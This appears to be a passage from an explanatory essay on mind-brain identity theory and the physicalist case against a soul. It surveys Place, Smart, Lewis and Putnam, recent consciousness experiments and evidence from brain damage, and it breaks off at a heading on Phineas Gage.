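# Mind-brain identity and the physicalist case against a separate soul

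## What do identity theorists and believers in a soul disagree about?

The mind–body problem is the question of how thoughts, feelings and decisions relate to the body, and above all to the brain. Physicalism is the view that everything that exists, minds included, is physical or wholly fixed by what is physical. Its best-known rival is belief in a soul, a non-physical thing that thinks and feels and could in principle exist without the body. For a long time philosophers and theologians argued the matter with very little evidence from the brain. Doctors and neuroscientists have since collected a great deal, and physicalists rely on it heavily, but how strongly it supports their view is still disputed.

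Substance dualism is the belief that a person has, or is, a non-physical soul distinct from the body. "Non-physical" here means more than invisible, since air is invisible but still physical. As Gennaro and Fishman (2015) point out in *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated*, people who believe in a non-physical mind mean something outside space that no instrument could detect, even in principle.

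### One burnt hand, four accounts

A cook takes hold of a hot pan. Her hand jerks back, it hurts, she thinks that she should have used a cloth, and she decides to turn on the cold tap. Identity theorists and believers in a soul both accept the physiology. Heat sets off nerve endings in her skin, signals run up her arm to the spinal cord, and a reflex there starts the hand moving before she feels anything. Other signals go on to the brain, and activity in the areas that control movement later sends her arm to the tap. The two sides disagree about whether this physical account leaves out her pain, her thought and her decision.

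Identity theorists hold that an account of the cook's brain processes leaves nothing out, because her pain, regret and decision are among those processes. The philosophers U.T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J.J.C. Smart worked out the modern theory in the 1950s. Smart's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the view that experiences "just are brain processes, not merely correlated with brain processes". Place compared this to the discovery that lightning is an electric discharge. The flash and the discharge are one event, which people knew by sight long before anyone knew its nature. Likewise, "pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning but, if the theory is right, refer to the same thing. The claim is about states and processes, so it doesn't commit anyone to saying that a mind weighs as much as a brain.

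Identity theory has a stronger and a weaker form. Type identity, the stronger form, is the view that each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state, so that pain is the same sort of neural activity in everyone. (Philosophers write "C-fibre excitation" as a stand-in for whatever that activity turns out to be.) Token identity is the view that each individual mental event is a physical event. On this view, one person's pain is something physical going on in her, and an octopus's pain may be physically quite different. Type identity entails token identity, but token identity does not entail type identity, as Jerry Fodor pointed out in an argument reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*. Clocks are a rough parallel, since every clock is a physical object but sundials and quartz watches don't belong to a single physical kind.

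Property dualists agree with identity theorists that there is no separate soul, but they hold that conscious experience is non-physical. Suppose a cook burns her hand and puts it under the tap. On their view, the way the burn feels to her is a non-physical property of her brain or of her as a person, so a complete physical description of her nerves would still omit it. Property dualists disagree among themselves about whether the feeling has physical effects. Epiphenomenalists think that brain activity produces the feeling but that the feeling causes nothing physical, so it plays no part in getting her hand under the tap. Other property dualists think it helps to move her arm.

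The classic statement of substance dualism is Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes wrote that he had a clear idea of himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and a clear idea of body as a thing that takes up space and does not think. He concluded that his mind was distinct from his body and could exist without it. He explained injury using the example of a hurt foot, but the explanation also applies to a hand. Nerves run from the limb to the brain like cords. A violent movement at the far end tugs the innermost part of the brain, and this motion makes the mind feel a pain as if in the limb, which spurs the mind to do what it can about the cause. He thought that some bodily movements need no mind, and the cook's first jerk could be one of them, but in his view her pain, regret and decision belong to the mind.

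Descartes took pain as a sign that mind and body are closely joined, almost mixed. A cook who burns herself feels pain, whereas a pilot learns of damage to his ship by looking at it. But Descartes also remarked that God could have arranged for the same motion in the brain to give the mind some quite different experience. Identity theorists disagree with him here. He treats the motion and the pain as two events that something has to connect, while they hold that the motion and the pain are the same event, so no connection is needed.

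Descartes also thought that some kinds of thinking depend on the brain more than others. He believed that picturing a triangle requires the mind to turn toward the body. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided figure well enough to tell it from a ten-thousand-sided one, but anyone can understand what it is. In his view, the mind understands such things by turning to its own ideas.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose followers are called Thomists, had drawn a line in a similar place for different reasons. On the reading in *Resurrection and the Separated Soul*, he took human beings to be material things and the soul to be the "form" of the body, the organisation that makes its matter a human being and gives it human powers, rather than a second thing inside it. Seeing and feeling are acts of soul and body together, and in *Summa Theologiae* Aquinas denied that the soul can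 see or feel without a bodily organ. He made an exception for understanding and will, which he thought use no organ. On this view, the cook's pain is an act of her living body, but her grasp of the general truth that hot iron burns, and her choice to act on it, come from immaterial powers.

According to Aquinas, intellect and will stay in the soul after death. The power of sensation remains only "virtually", meaning that the soul could give rise to it again, so a separated soul could not feel a burn. The Thomist text *The Separated Soul* argues that the soul is better off with a body because, during life, the intellect relies on the senses for its natural objects.

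### Dependence, identity and the denial of a soul

People who argue from facts about the brain often conflate three claims. The dependence thesis is that human consciousness needs a working brain to exist. The identity claim is that mental states are brain states. The denial of the soul is that no non-physical thing does our thinking and feeling.

| Position | Does consciousness need a working brain? | Are mental states brain states? | Is there a soul? |
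|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Property dualism | Yes | No | No |
| Descartes | For sensing and imagining; not for pure understanding | No | Yes |
| Thomism | For sensing, always; for understanding, only indirectly and only during life | No | Yes, as the form of the body |

Identity is the strongest of the three. If every human mental state is a brain process, then there is no human consciousness without brain processes, so dependence follows. There is also nothing left for a soul to do, so there is no soul in the sense defined above. However, a token identity theorist, who claims only that each mental event is some physical event, may allow that an artificial replacement for the brain could keep a person's consciousness going. On this view, consciousness depends on something physical, which so far has always been a brain.

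The mind could depend on the brain without being identical to it, just as a shadow depends on the object that casts it but is a different thing. Property dualists hold that experience depends on the brain in this way. They also deny that there is a soul, so someone can reject the soul without accepting identity theory. Gennaro and Fishman stress that both property dualism and epiphenomenalism are compatible with the dependence thesis. They favour identity theory but say that their case against an afterlife doesn't require it.

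The evidence from neuroscience bears most directly on whether consciousness depends on the brain. Whether that dependence rules out a soul is a harder question. The evidence comes from living people, so a dualist can accept that consciousness needs a working brain while soul and body are joined, but hold that this changes at death. A physicalist can fairly ask what reason there is, apart from the wish to keep the soul, to think that a dependence with no known exception ends at death. Answering that requires a judgement about which view is more plausible, and the question does not show that the dualist's position is contradictory.

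Even if consciousness always depends on a brain, including after death, a soul might go on existing without being conscious, as a person does in dreamless sleep. A believer in bodily resurrection might also agree that consciousness needs a brain and expect God to supply one. But this dependence does rule out a conscious life after death without a brain. That is a serious loss for the believer, because the usual Western hope is for one's own consciousness and memories to carry on.

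The table also shows roughly which evidence could count against these positions. On all four, we should expect brain damage to disturb sight or pain. But Descartes and Aquinas separated understanding from the bodily organs, and Aquinas also separated the will, so findings about reasoning, purpose and moral judgement challenge their views more than findings about the senses do.

### How researchers study a brain

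The oldest method is to examine people with a lesion, an area of the brain damaged by a stroke, tumour, wound or disease, and find out what they can no longer do. Researchers can also record healthy brains while volunteers carry out tasks. Electroencephalography (EEG) detects electrical activity through the scalp, magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields that accompany it, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood flow that accompany nerve cell activity.

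Two other methods change what the brain is doing. In intracranial stimulation, surgeons pass a small current through electrodes on or in the brain of an awake patient, who can report the effects. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) needs no surgery. It sends magnetic pulses through the skull to briefly alter activity in a patch of cortex, the brain's outer layer. Researchers sometimes call the result a "virtual lesion". Unlike a real lesion, it wears off, so they can compare the same person with and without it. In animals, they can get a similar effect by cooling a small area of the brain, and have used this to interfere with abilities as narrow as telling where a sound comes from.

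Recording brain activity yields only correlations, which can have several explanations. If a patch of cortex becomes active whenever volunteers feel painful heat on the hand, the activity might be the pain itself or an early step toward it, or it might reflect surprise or the effort of keeping the hand still. Intervening on the patch can test whether the activity contributes to the pain. If a pulse there dulls the pain and an identical pulse a few centimetres away does not, the activity probably does contribute.

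Intervening in the brain thus gives much better evidence that the mind depends on it than recording its activity does. But this does not settle whether the mind is the brain, because a cause can be distinct from its effect. Descartes wrote that a disturbance anywhere along the nerve from foot to brain, or in the brain itself, would make the mind feel pain in the foot, so he would have readily accepted that a surgeon's electrode could produce a tingle. Gennaro and Fishman grant that correlation is neither identity nor cause, and they argue that dependence best explains the findings taken together.

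### Who holds what

Philosophers lean toward physicalism, but not overwhelmingly. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey from late 2020 to which they invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed it, though they were not a random sample of those invited. Among those who answered the question about mind, 51.9% accepted or leaned toward physicalism, 32.1% accepted or leaned toward non-physicalism, and 15.9% gave some other answer.

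"Non-physicalism" covers property dualists as well as believers in a soul, so the 32.1% does not measure belief in souls. Of the roughly one thousand people who answered a narrower question about consciousness, 33.0% favored functionalism (the view that what makes something a pain is the job it does, whatever it is made of), 22.0% favored dualism of either sort, and 13.3% favored identity theory. Identity theory by that name is therefore a minority view even among physicalists, although a functionalist can readily accept token identity. Twelve respondents wrote in hylomorphism, the family of views that includes Aquinas's.

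By contrast, Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025) reports that 86% of American adults surveyed in 2023–24 said humans have a soul or spirit in addition to a physical body. That view was held by 95% of Christians, 88% of Muslims, 74% of Jews and 67% of agnostics. Only 67% of all adults believed in heaven, so a fair number of Americans believe in a soul but not in heaven.

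One-third of atheists also said that humans have a soul, but only 19% said that there is something spiritual beyond the natural world. Some atheists must therefore have said yes to a soul but not to anything spiritual beyond nature, and by "soul" they probably did not mean Descartes's unextended thinking thing. The 86% is best read as an upper limit on belief in the kind of soul philosophers argue about.

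Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025), in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness*, asked laypeople whether consciousness and digestion consist of something physical, whether a physical basis is necessary and sufficient for each, and whether each interacts with the physical world. Participants generally treated digestion as physical. Their judgements about consciousness were mixed, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul gave more non-physicalist answers.

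## Why say that mental states are brain processes and not merely tied to them?

Suppose neuroscientists found a pattern of brain activity that accompanies every pain. A property dualist and an identity theorist could both accept the finding and still disagree about whether the pain and the activity are one thing or two. The philosophers who revived identity theory in the 1950s knew they had to show that it makes sense to call a pain a brain process, and then find some reason beyond the correlation to believe it.

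### One event, two descriptions

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place proposed identity theory as a scientific hypothesis, like the hypothesis that lightning is a motion of electric charges. Many philosophers of the time thought they could refute it without any evidence about the brain. People can describe their aches without knowing that they have brains, and there is no contradiction in saying that a man is in pain while nothing is going on in his brain. The critics concluded that aches and brain processes must be different things.

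Place replied that critics of the identity claim had confused two uses of the word "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition. "His table is an old packing case" is not, because nobody could work it out from the meaning of "table", but the table and the packing case are still the same object. Place meant "consciousness is a process in the brain" in the second way. He also used the example of a cloud, which looks fleecy from the ground but turns out to be a mass of tiny droplets when we are inside it. The word "cloud" doesn't mean "mass of droplets", since clouds in fairy tales can be solid, but a cloud is still a mass of droplets.

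Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, made a similar point with two names for a planet. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" mean different things, and a nation of late risers might know only the evening name, but both names refer to Venus. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958, reissued in 1967), Feigl noted that Anthony Eden was acquainted with Queen Elizabeth II, while he himself knew of her only from newspapers and pictures, but they had the same woman in mind. He thought that someone in pain and a physiologist studying that person's brain likewise know the same process in different ways.

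Smart gave the same kind of reply to people who can imagine turning to stone and still having aches. We can imagine that lightning isn't electrical, but it is. The reply also applies to Descartes, who argued from his clear idea of a thinking thing without a body. But the reply assumes that a true identity could have been false, which the philosopher Saul Kripke later denied.

So far this shows only that identity is possible. Place's later survey *Identity Theories* quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1933 remark that "a perfect correlation is identity". But correlation is not enough, since the tides vary with the moon's phases and nobody thinks that a table of tide levels is a record of those phases. Place proposed a stricter test. We treat two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific account directly explains what ordinary observers report. For example, the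 motion of electric charges through the air produces the light that makes people report a flash of lightning. The moon's phase explains tide measurements only indirectly, by way of the sea. To meet Place's test, neuroscientists would have to use the brain process to explain why a person reports the experience she does.

Place, Feigl and Smart applied the theory only to experiences such as pains, images and the way things look. They thought that knowing, believing, wanting and intending were mostly matters of what a person is able or inclined to do. So the original theory did not include the claim that a purpose or a moral judgement is a brain process. D.M. Armstrong extended the theory to belief, desire and voluntary action in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968).

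### Smart's orange after-image

If you look at a bright lamp and then at a blank wall, you may seem to see a coloured patch, called an after-image. Smart's example was roundish and blurry, yellowish at the edge and orange in the middle. He preferred after-images to pains because "pain" also implies distress. Nothing on the wall is orange, and a surgeon who opened Smart's skull would find nothing orange there either, so it can seem that the orange thing exists in a non-physical mind.

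Place called the reasoning behind this the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of supposing that a person who describes how things look is describing objects on a sort of inner cinema screen. He found it in the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who traced sunlight through the eye to the cortex and then thought he needed a second, mental series of events to account for the bright disc that a person sees. In Place's view, we learn colour words from things like leaves and lamps, and only afterwards use them to describe experience. Someone who reports a green after-image is saying that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at a green patch of light, so her experience doesn't have to be green. Smart likewise argued that the experience of seeing green wallpaper can't itself be green. On his view, there is no after-image, only the experience of having one, and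 that experience is a brain process.

Smart found another objection harder, one he credited to the philosopher Max Black. We pick out Venus as the Morning Star by one property and as the Evening Star by another. Likewise, if an experience is a brain process, we must pick it out by two properties. One is electrical or chemical. The other seems to be how the experience feels, which looks like a non-physical property of the brain process, as property dualists claim.

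Smart argued that a report of an after-image doesn't mention any nonphysical property. When he says that he has a yellowish-orange after-image, he means roughly that there is "something going on which is like what is going on when" he is awake, with his eyes open, and looking at an orange in good light. He called these words "topic-neutral" because they leave open whether what is going on is physical. In the same way, a person who has never heard of doctors can correctly report that someone is in the room when a doctor is there.

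David Chalmers objects that "something going on" is either too broad or too narrow. If it covers everything, it includes Smart's heartbeat, since his heart also beats when he sees an orange. If it covers only experiences, the analysis assumes the notion it was supposed to explain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart replied that the analysis concerns what *typically* goes on in such cases, and hearts beat at other times too. This reply is less effective against unconscious processing in the eye and the early visual system, much of which is also typical of seeing an orange.

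A further difficulty arises if a woman who has never seen anything orange first experiences the colour in an after-image. She has nothing to compare it with, but she would seem to learn something about it straight away. Smart could reply that she learns only that something new is going on, and that she can recognise it if it happens again. Many people find that hard to believe. Smart admitted that his answer depends on our being able to notice that two things are alike without being able to say how, and he wasn't sure we can.

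Feigl accepted that we are directly acquainted with how experiences feel. But he pointed out that physiologists know brain processes only indirectly, through instruments and their own senses, so their descriptions leave open what those processes are like in themselves. He suggested that we know what a few of these processes are like because they are our experiences. This view takes experience more seriously than Smart's does, but it also makes Feigl's physicalism look rather like property dualism. By 1967 he admitted having doubts about the theory, though he still found its basic idea plausible if it could be stated more carefully.

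### Simplicity and "nomological danglers"

Smart's main positive reason was simplicity. His opponent here is the epiphenomenalist, for whom feelings have no physical effects. The argument runs as follows.

1. Each kind of sensation goes with some kind of brain process.
2. Identity theory and epiphenomenalism fit this equally well, and no experiment could decide between them.
3. No philosophical argument forces us to be dualists.
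4. Epiphenomenalists need a large number of extra basic laws to connect brain processes with sensations, and identity theorists need none.
5. When two theories fit the facts equally well, we should accept the simpler one.

The conclusion is that we should accept identity theory.

Feigl called the extra laws that dualism needs "nomological danglers" ("nomological" means "having to do with laws"). An ordinary law of physics connects things that any competent observer can check, but these would connect a brain process, which anyone can check, with a feeling that only one person can. Nobody could derive them from the rest of science, however complete it became, so they would be left dangling. Smart also used the word for the sensations themselves. His own objection to the laws was that basic laws, as far as we know, concern simple things such as particles, whereas these would apply only to billions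 of neurons in a very particular arrangement.

Smart compared epiphenomenalism to the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God made the earth about six thousand years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but anyone who accepts it must also accept millions of unexplained facts about old bones. Smart admitted that much of his case was a matter of temperament, and called his opening statement of it "largely a confession of faith".

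Simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory over another only if both explain the facts equally well. A theory of lightning that left out the flash would be simpler than ours, but it would explain less. If property dualists are right that a full physical description leaves out how an after-image looks, then identity theory also explains less than dualism, and its simplicity is not a reason to prefer it. Smart recognized this and made his conclusion conditional on the two theories being equally consistent with the facts. His argument therefore depends on his treatment of the orange after-image.

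The Gosse comparison may also be unfair. Chalmers hopes that the laws connecting physical processes with experience will be few and simple. If they are, adding them would be more like adding electromagnetism to Newton's physics than like believing in ready-made fossils. But nobody has yet produced such laws. Dualists who give up mental things and keep only mental properties still face Smart's complaint. In a passage quoted in *Mind-Body Identity and Irreducible Properties*, he wrote that irreducible properties of brain processes would be danglers just as much as separate mental entities would.

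Unlike epiphenomenalists, most people who believe in a soul think that it moves the body, and so that some events in the brain have causes no physiologist will find there. Because this is a claim about what happens in brains, experiments can count against it. Their theory is also less simple than epiphenomenalism, because it adds a soul for each person as well as extra laws. But they usually believe in the soul for other reasons, which they would say justify the extra complexity.

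### Lewis's argument from causal roles

David Lewis thought that identity theorists could make their case without appealing to simplicity. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) starts from a bicycle lock with numbered rings. All that most of us know about the lock's unlocked state is that setting the right combination produces it and that it lets the lock open when we pull. Inside the lock are slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. The alignment of the slots therefore has exactly the causal role of the unlocked state, so in this lock the two are the same state, and the alignment doesn't merely accompany being unlocked.

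Lewis argued about experience in the same way.

1. What makes a state an experience of a certain kind is its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes.
2. The typical effects of experiences include physical events, such as a cry or the withdrawal of a hand.
3. Physical events have only physical explanations, so nothing non-physical brings them about.

It follows that experiences are physical, and the only physical states that could plausibly have the right causes and effects are states of the nervous system. If the premises are true, nothing non-physical could be a pain, so the argument doesn't need to appeal to simplicity to rule out non-physical pains.

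Lewis included "typically" in his definition because an actor can fake pain for a lifetime and a paralysed patient can be in pain without ever showing it. The typical effects of an experience may include other experiences, such as being aware of it.

An epiphenomenalist might say that non-physical pains should count as partial causes of a cry of pain because they so reliably accompany their physical counterparts. Lewis replied that a machine's "power on" light is perfectly correlated with the current, but it doesn't drive the motor.

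A believer in the soul can reject the claim that physical events have only physical explanations, which philosophers now usually discuss as the principle of causal closure. Lewis respected this position, calling the ordinary person's dualism "a worthy opponent" because it risks refutation, though he expected progress in physiology to make it incredible. His argument gives a believer in the soul reason to change her mind only if she accepts causal closure, which she is likely to deny unless the evidence from physiology persuades her.

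Property dualists usually object instead to the claim that experiences are defined by what they do. They say that a state is a pain because it hurts, and that we can imagine a state that has all the usual causes and effects of pain but doesn't hurt. Lewis supported his definition, without claiming to prove it, by pointing out that we explain what an experience is by giving its usual causes and effects. That is true, but it doesn't show that there is nothing else to say about the experience.

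However, his definition seems to fit intentions much better than pains. A state with no tendency to get anyone to the station would hardly be an intention to catch a train, and the same goes for a decision to keep a promise. For purpose and practical reasoning, then, the case for identity depends mostly on whether physical causes are enough to explain what people do.

### Does identity explain the correlations?

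In *Sensations* (1991), Christopher Hill argued that type identity is the best explanation of the link between mind and brain, and that we should accept it for that reason, as we do other good explanations. He held that kinds of sensation regularly occur with kinds of brain activity, and that this pattern needs explaining. If the sensation is the brain activity, the two must occur together. To explain the pattern, dualists have to add a law connecting the two, or both a soul and a law.

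Suppose a bank clerk notices that two customers always withdraw cash in the same town on the same day. She may suspect that they are one customer with two accounts, which would leave no coincidence to explain.

Jaegwon Kim objected, in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), that identity doesn't explain the correlation. If pain is C-fibre activity, then "pain occurs whenever C-fibre activity does" amounts to "pain occurs whenever pain does", which needs no explanation. Identity theorists can reasonably answer that removing the need for an explanation is as good as giving one. Smart had already pointed out that a thing can't be correlated with itself.

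A more serious problem is that causation would produce the same pattern. Thunder, for example, goes with lightning because lightning causes it. The clerk can settle her question by comparing photographs of the two customers, but nobody can compare a feeling with a brain process in that way, because only one person has the feeling. Hill's argument must therefore also appeal to simplicity to defeat the dualist view that brain activity causes pain by a basic law.

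Place's test does give identity theorists further support. If a person says that a stationary light appears to move, Place thought that a physiologist could explain this by showing that her brain is doing what it normally does when she watches something moving. Each such explanation leaves dualists with one fewer detail of experience that only they can explain. They are still left with the fact that experience feels like anything at all.

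### Octopuses and other minds

The best-known objection to type identity comes from Hilary Putnam's "Psychological Predicates" (1967). If pain is one kind of brain state, then every creature that can feel pain must be capable of that state, and every creature that can't feel pain must be incapable of it. But people, reptiles and octopuses have very different nervous systems, and an octopus has most of its neurons in its arms. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one mental state, perhaps hunger, has one physical basis in mammals and another in octopuses. A single such case would refute the theory in its general form. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that different physical states can "realize", or amount to, the same mental state.

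Many physicalists adopted token identity instead, which Putnam's argument does not refute. Others, including Putnam, became functionalists. Putnam proposed that pain is the state of having some internal state that plays a certain role. Lewis instead identified pain with whatever state plays that role in a given creature. He had already written that being unlocked is alignment of slots "for these locks", so he could likewise say that pain is one state in people and another in octopuses. On this view, type identity holds only within a species, or within a smaller group if human brains differ enough.

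Other identity theorists think Putnam's case is weaker than it looks. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that a physical difference counts only if it changes how the job gets done. Steel and aluminium corkscrews pull corks in the same way, but a device that pumps air under the cork removes it differently. By this standard, some famous examples are doubtful. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could see with it. But that part developed much of the organisation of ordinary visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply than normal, so this may not be a case of the same ability in a different kind of tissue.

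William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that critics of type identity often describe minds loosely and brains in detail. "Hungry" applies to both people and octopuses, but so does an equally loose description of their nervous systems, such as "has a nervous system that tracks energy reserves". If we describe human hunger as precisely as we describe human neurons, an octopus may not share it. Hill, who rejected functionalism about sensations, can similarly say that a silicon robot might act exactly as if it were in pain without having the sensation we have.

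These replies make it harder to refute type identity by citing octopuses, but they have a drawback. If a creature with a very different brain were plainly suffering, a type-identity theorist would have to say either that it was not in pain or that "pain" covers more than one kind of state. The first answer seems callous, and the second is more or less Lewis's view.

Multiple realizability gives little support to belief in souls. It is a claim about how many kinds of physical thing could have a mind, and every creature Putnam used as evidence has a nervous system. Functionalism does not strictly rule souls out, since Putnam noted that a body together with a soul could have the organisation he described. Lewis likewise allowed that his definition of experience could fit either neurons or ectoplasm. But a functionalist who grants that a soul could play the role that defines a mental state must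 also grant that neurons could play it. Anyone who thinks souls actually play it would need evidence that neurons do not.

### Which brain process?

Smart admitted in 1959 that nobody knew what distinguishes the brain processes that are experiences from those that are not. To state a full identity, an identity theorist still has to replace the placeholder "C-fibre activity" with the actual brain process. In recent years neuroscientists have tested rival theories against each other to try to settle at least where to look for these processes.

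*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test, run by the Cogitate Consortium. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies information about it and broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a whole. Supporters of this theory measure that power with a quantity called phi, which they expect to be highest towards the back of the cortex.

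Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure before anyone collected the data. Researchers with no stake in either theory then ran the study. They showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. They scanned 120 participants with fMRI and 102 with MEG. The other 34 were patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Participants watched for a few target pictures, and the researchers focused on the others to separate seeing from the effort of doing the task.

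| What the researchers tested | Prediction of integrated information theorists | Prediction of workspace theorists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what the person is seeing | The back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas revealed the category, but only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted; the prefrontal cortex responded to the picture's arrival but not to its removal |
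| Which areas work in step | Areas at the back, throughout | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | No lasting link at the back; a brief link with the prefrontal cortex on one of two measures |

Software could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using the electrodes at the back of the cortex, and about 70% of the time using the prefrontal electrodes. Guessing would give 50%. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back showed activity that lasted as long as the picture. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. A looser, exploratory analysis found one that did, but it responded too early to fit the theory. Weak signals are unlikely to explain the misses, because the pictures were easy to see and the same analysis found paired responses elsewhere in the brain.

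The results therefore weaken both theories but refute neither. The experimenters tested where each theory's supporters expect to find consciousness in the brain, and they acknowledge that a supporter could change the location and keep the core idea. The experiment also had no condition in which people failed to see the pictures, so an area whose activity reveals what someone is looking at might be part of the experience or might only supply information to it. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. The University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* mentions a second large experiment on the two theories, whose results the consortium was still analysing. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe plans for similar tests in monkeys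 and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

Some researchers doubt that the field is asking the right question. Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, two members of the Cogitate team, argue in The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) that the problem may be the assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream. If it is not, researchers may be wrong to look for brain activity that lasts exactly as long as the picture is shown. The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen go further. Highfield (2026) reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* that they think the grand theories have not proved their worth.

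An identity theorist can leave open for a while which brain process a given mental state is. People had good reason to think that lightning was electrical long before they understood how clouds become charged, which physicists still haven't fully worked out. This gap doesn't favour dualism either, since a property dualist who believes in laws connecting the brain with experience also has to say which brain processes the laws apply to.

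Even if one theory clearly won, the dispute over octopuses would remain open. Both theories combine an abstract idea, such as broadcasting or integration, with a claim about where it happens in the human brain. A functionalist would identify consciousness with the broadcasting, and could expect to find consciousness in a suitable machine. A type-identity theorist would identify it with the particular activity of human nerve cells that does the broadcasting, and experiments on human volunteers can't show whether she is right.

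## What does brain damage show about the mind?

One of the best-known arguments for physicalism is based on the mental losses that follow brain damage. Gennaro and Fishman give a modern version of it.

1. Damage to particular parts of the brain takes away particular mental abilities, including memory, recognition and judgement.
2. We should expect this if consciousness depends on the brain, but not if the mind can work without one.
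3. So we have strong evidence that human consciousness needs a working brain.
4. The brain stops working at death.

The conclusion that human consciousness ends at death rests on the claim that the mind depends on the brain. This is weaker than the claim that the mind and brain are identical, so a property dualist could accept it.

Gennaro and Fishman add that the argument doesn't require each ability to have its own place in the brain. An ability could be spread across the whole brain and still vanish when the brain is gone. But selective losses are useful evidence because they are hard to explain if a damaged brain is like a bad telephone line, with the soul speaking clearly at the far end. That comparison would work better if damage always dimmed the whole mind evenly, but many losses are much narrower. Augustine and Fishman, in a companion chapter quoted at length in The Secular Frontier's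 *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* (2022), mention an area on the left side of the brain where damage leaves people unable to name tools, although they can still name other things.

### Amnesia

In 1953 surgeons tried to cure Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Afterwards he could no longer form lasting memories of his own life. He could not learn to recognise the staff who looked after him several times a day, or remember the way to the bathroom.

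*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies of patients with hippocampal damage. Researchers first thought that such patients kept their older memories. Most now think the patients have trouble recalling any past event vividly, however old, though some disagree. The patients still know facts about themselves, such as their home address and the name of their school. They also struggle to picture their own future or an invented scene with no particular time.

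Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, seems to affect memory differently from damage around the hippocampus. In one study, patients with ventromedial damage could choose a single moment from their past and describe it in as much detail as healthy people could, while patients with damage around the hippocampus could not. In another study, patients with ventromedial damage did badly when describing how a whole event unfolded over minutes or hours. The comparison is imperfect because injuries often also cut the connections between the two areas.

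Some patients with brain damage can tell a doctor where they went to school but say they cannot recall scenes from their past. They can still speak, so an inability to express their memories does not explain the loss. This is hard to explain if a soul stores a person's memories and recalls them without the brain's help. Descartes has a partial answer, since he thought that picturing things requires the mind to turn toward the body. He could say that recalling a birthday party is a kind of picturing, and that these patients have lost only that ability. But a soul that kept pure understanding and lost every scene from its past would know that a triangle has three sides and have no memory of its children.

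### Blindsight and denial of paralysis

Other patients lose awareness of something while keeping abilities that seem to require it. Blindsight usually follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Patients say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field, yet when they have to tell objects apart there, they do better than chance.

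A believer in the soul can explain blindsight quite well by saying that signals from the eyes still reach the parts of the brain that guide the patient's guesses but no longer reach the soul. All four positions described earlier, including Descartes's, also expect brain damage to disturb sight. Blindsight is therefore weak evidence against a soul. It is better evidence that a brain can sort objects without any awareness of them, and so that this task does not require a soul.

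Denial of paralysis, which doctors call anosognosia, is more awkward for dualists. After a stroke, a patient whose arm is plainly paralysed may insist that it isn't even weak. Gennaro and Fishman describe patients who say they slept on the arm and its strength will return in a few hours. Some claim that the doctor's arm is theirs. These patients can argue and make excuses, but they can't recognise an obvious fact about their own bodies.

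Descartes's comparison of a pilot and his ship helps here. If the rudder and all the instruments failed, a pilot with a sound mind would still soon realise that something was wrong, because the ship would not turn. The patient also has evidence, since her arm stays still when she tries to raise it, but she doesn't conclude that anything is wrong. The damage seems to have affected her judgement as well as the information that reaches her.

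However, researchers have not settled what causes the condition, and the evidence points to several areas of the brain. Some of the denial may also be ordinary self-protection, which people without brain damage show as well. Self-protection is a weaker explanation for people with Alzheimer's disease who don't realise that their memory is failing. Gennaro and Fishman report the suggestion that the disease removes recent memories and spares older ones, leaving patients with an out-of-date picture of themselves. These patients may think their memory is still good because they remember only the time when it was.

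### What happened to Phineas Gage?

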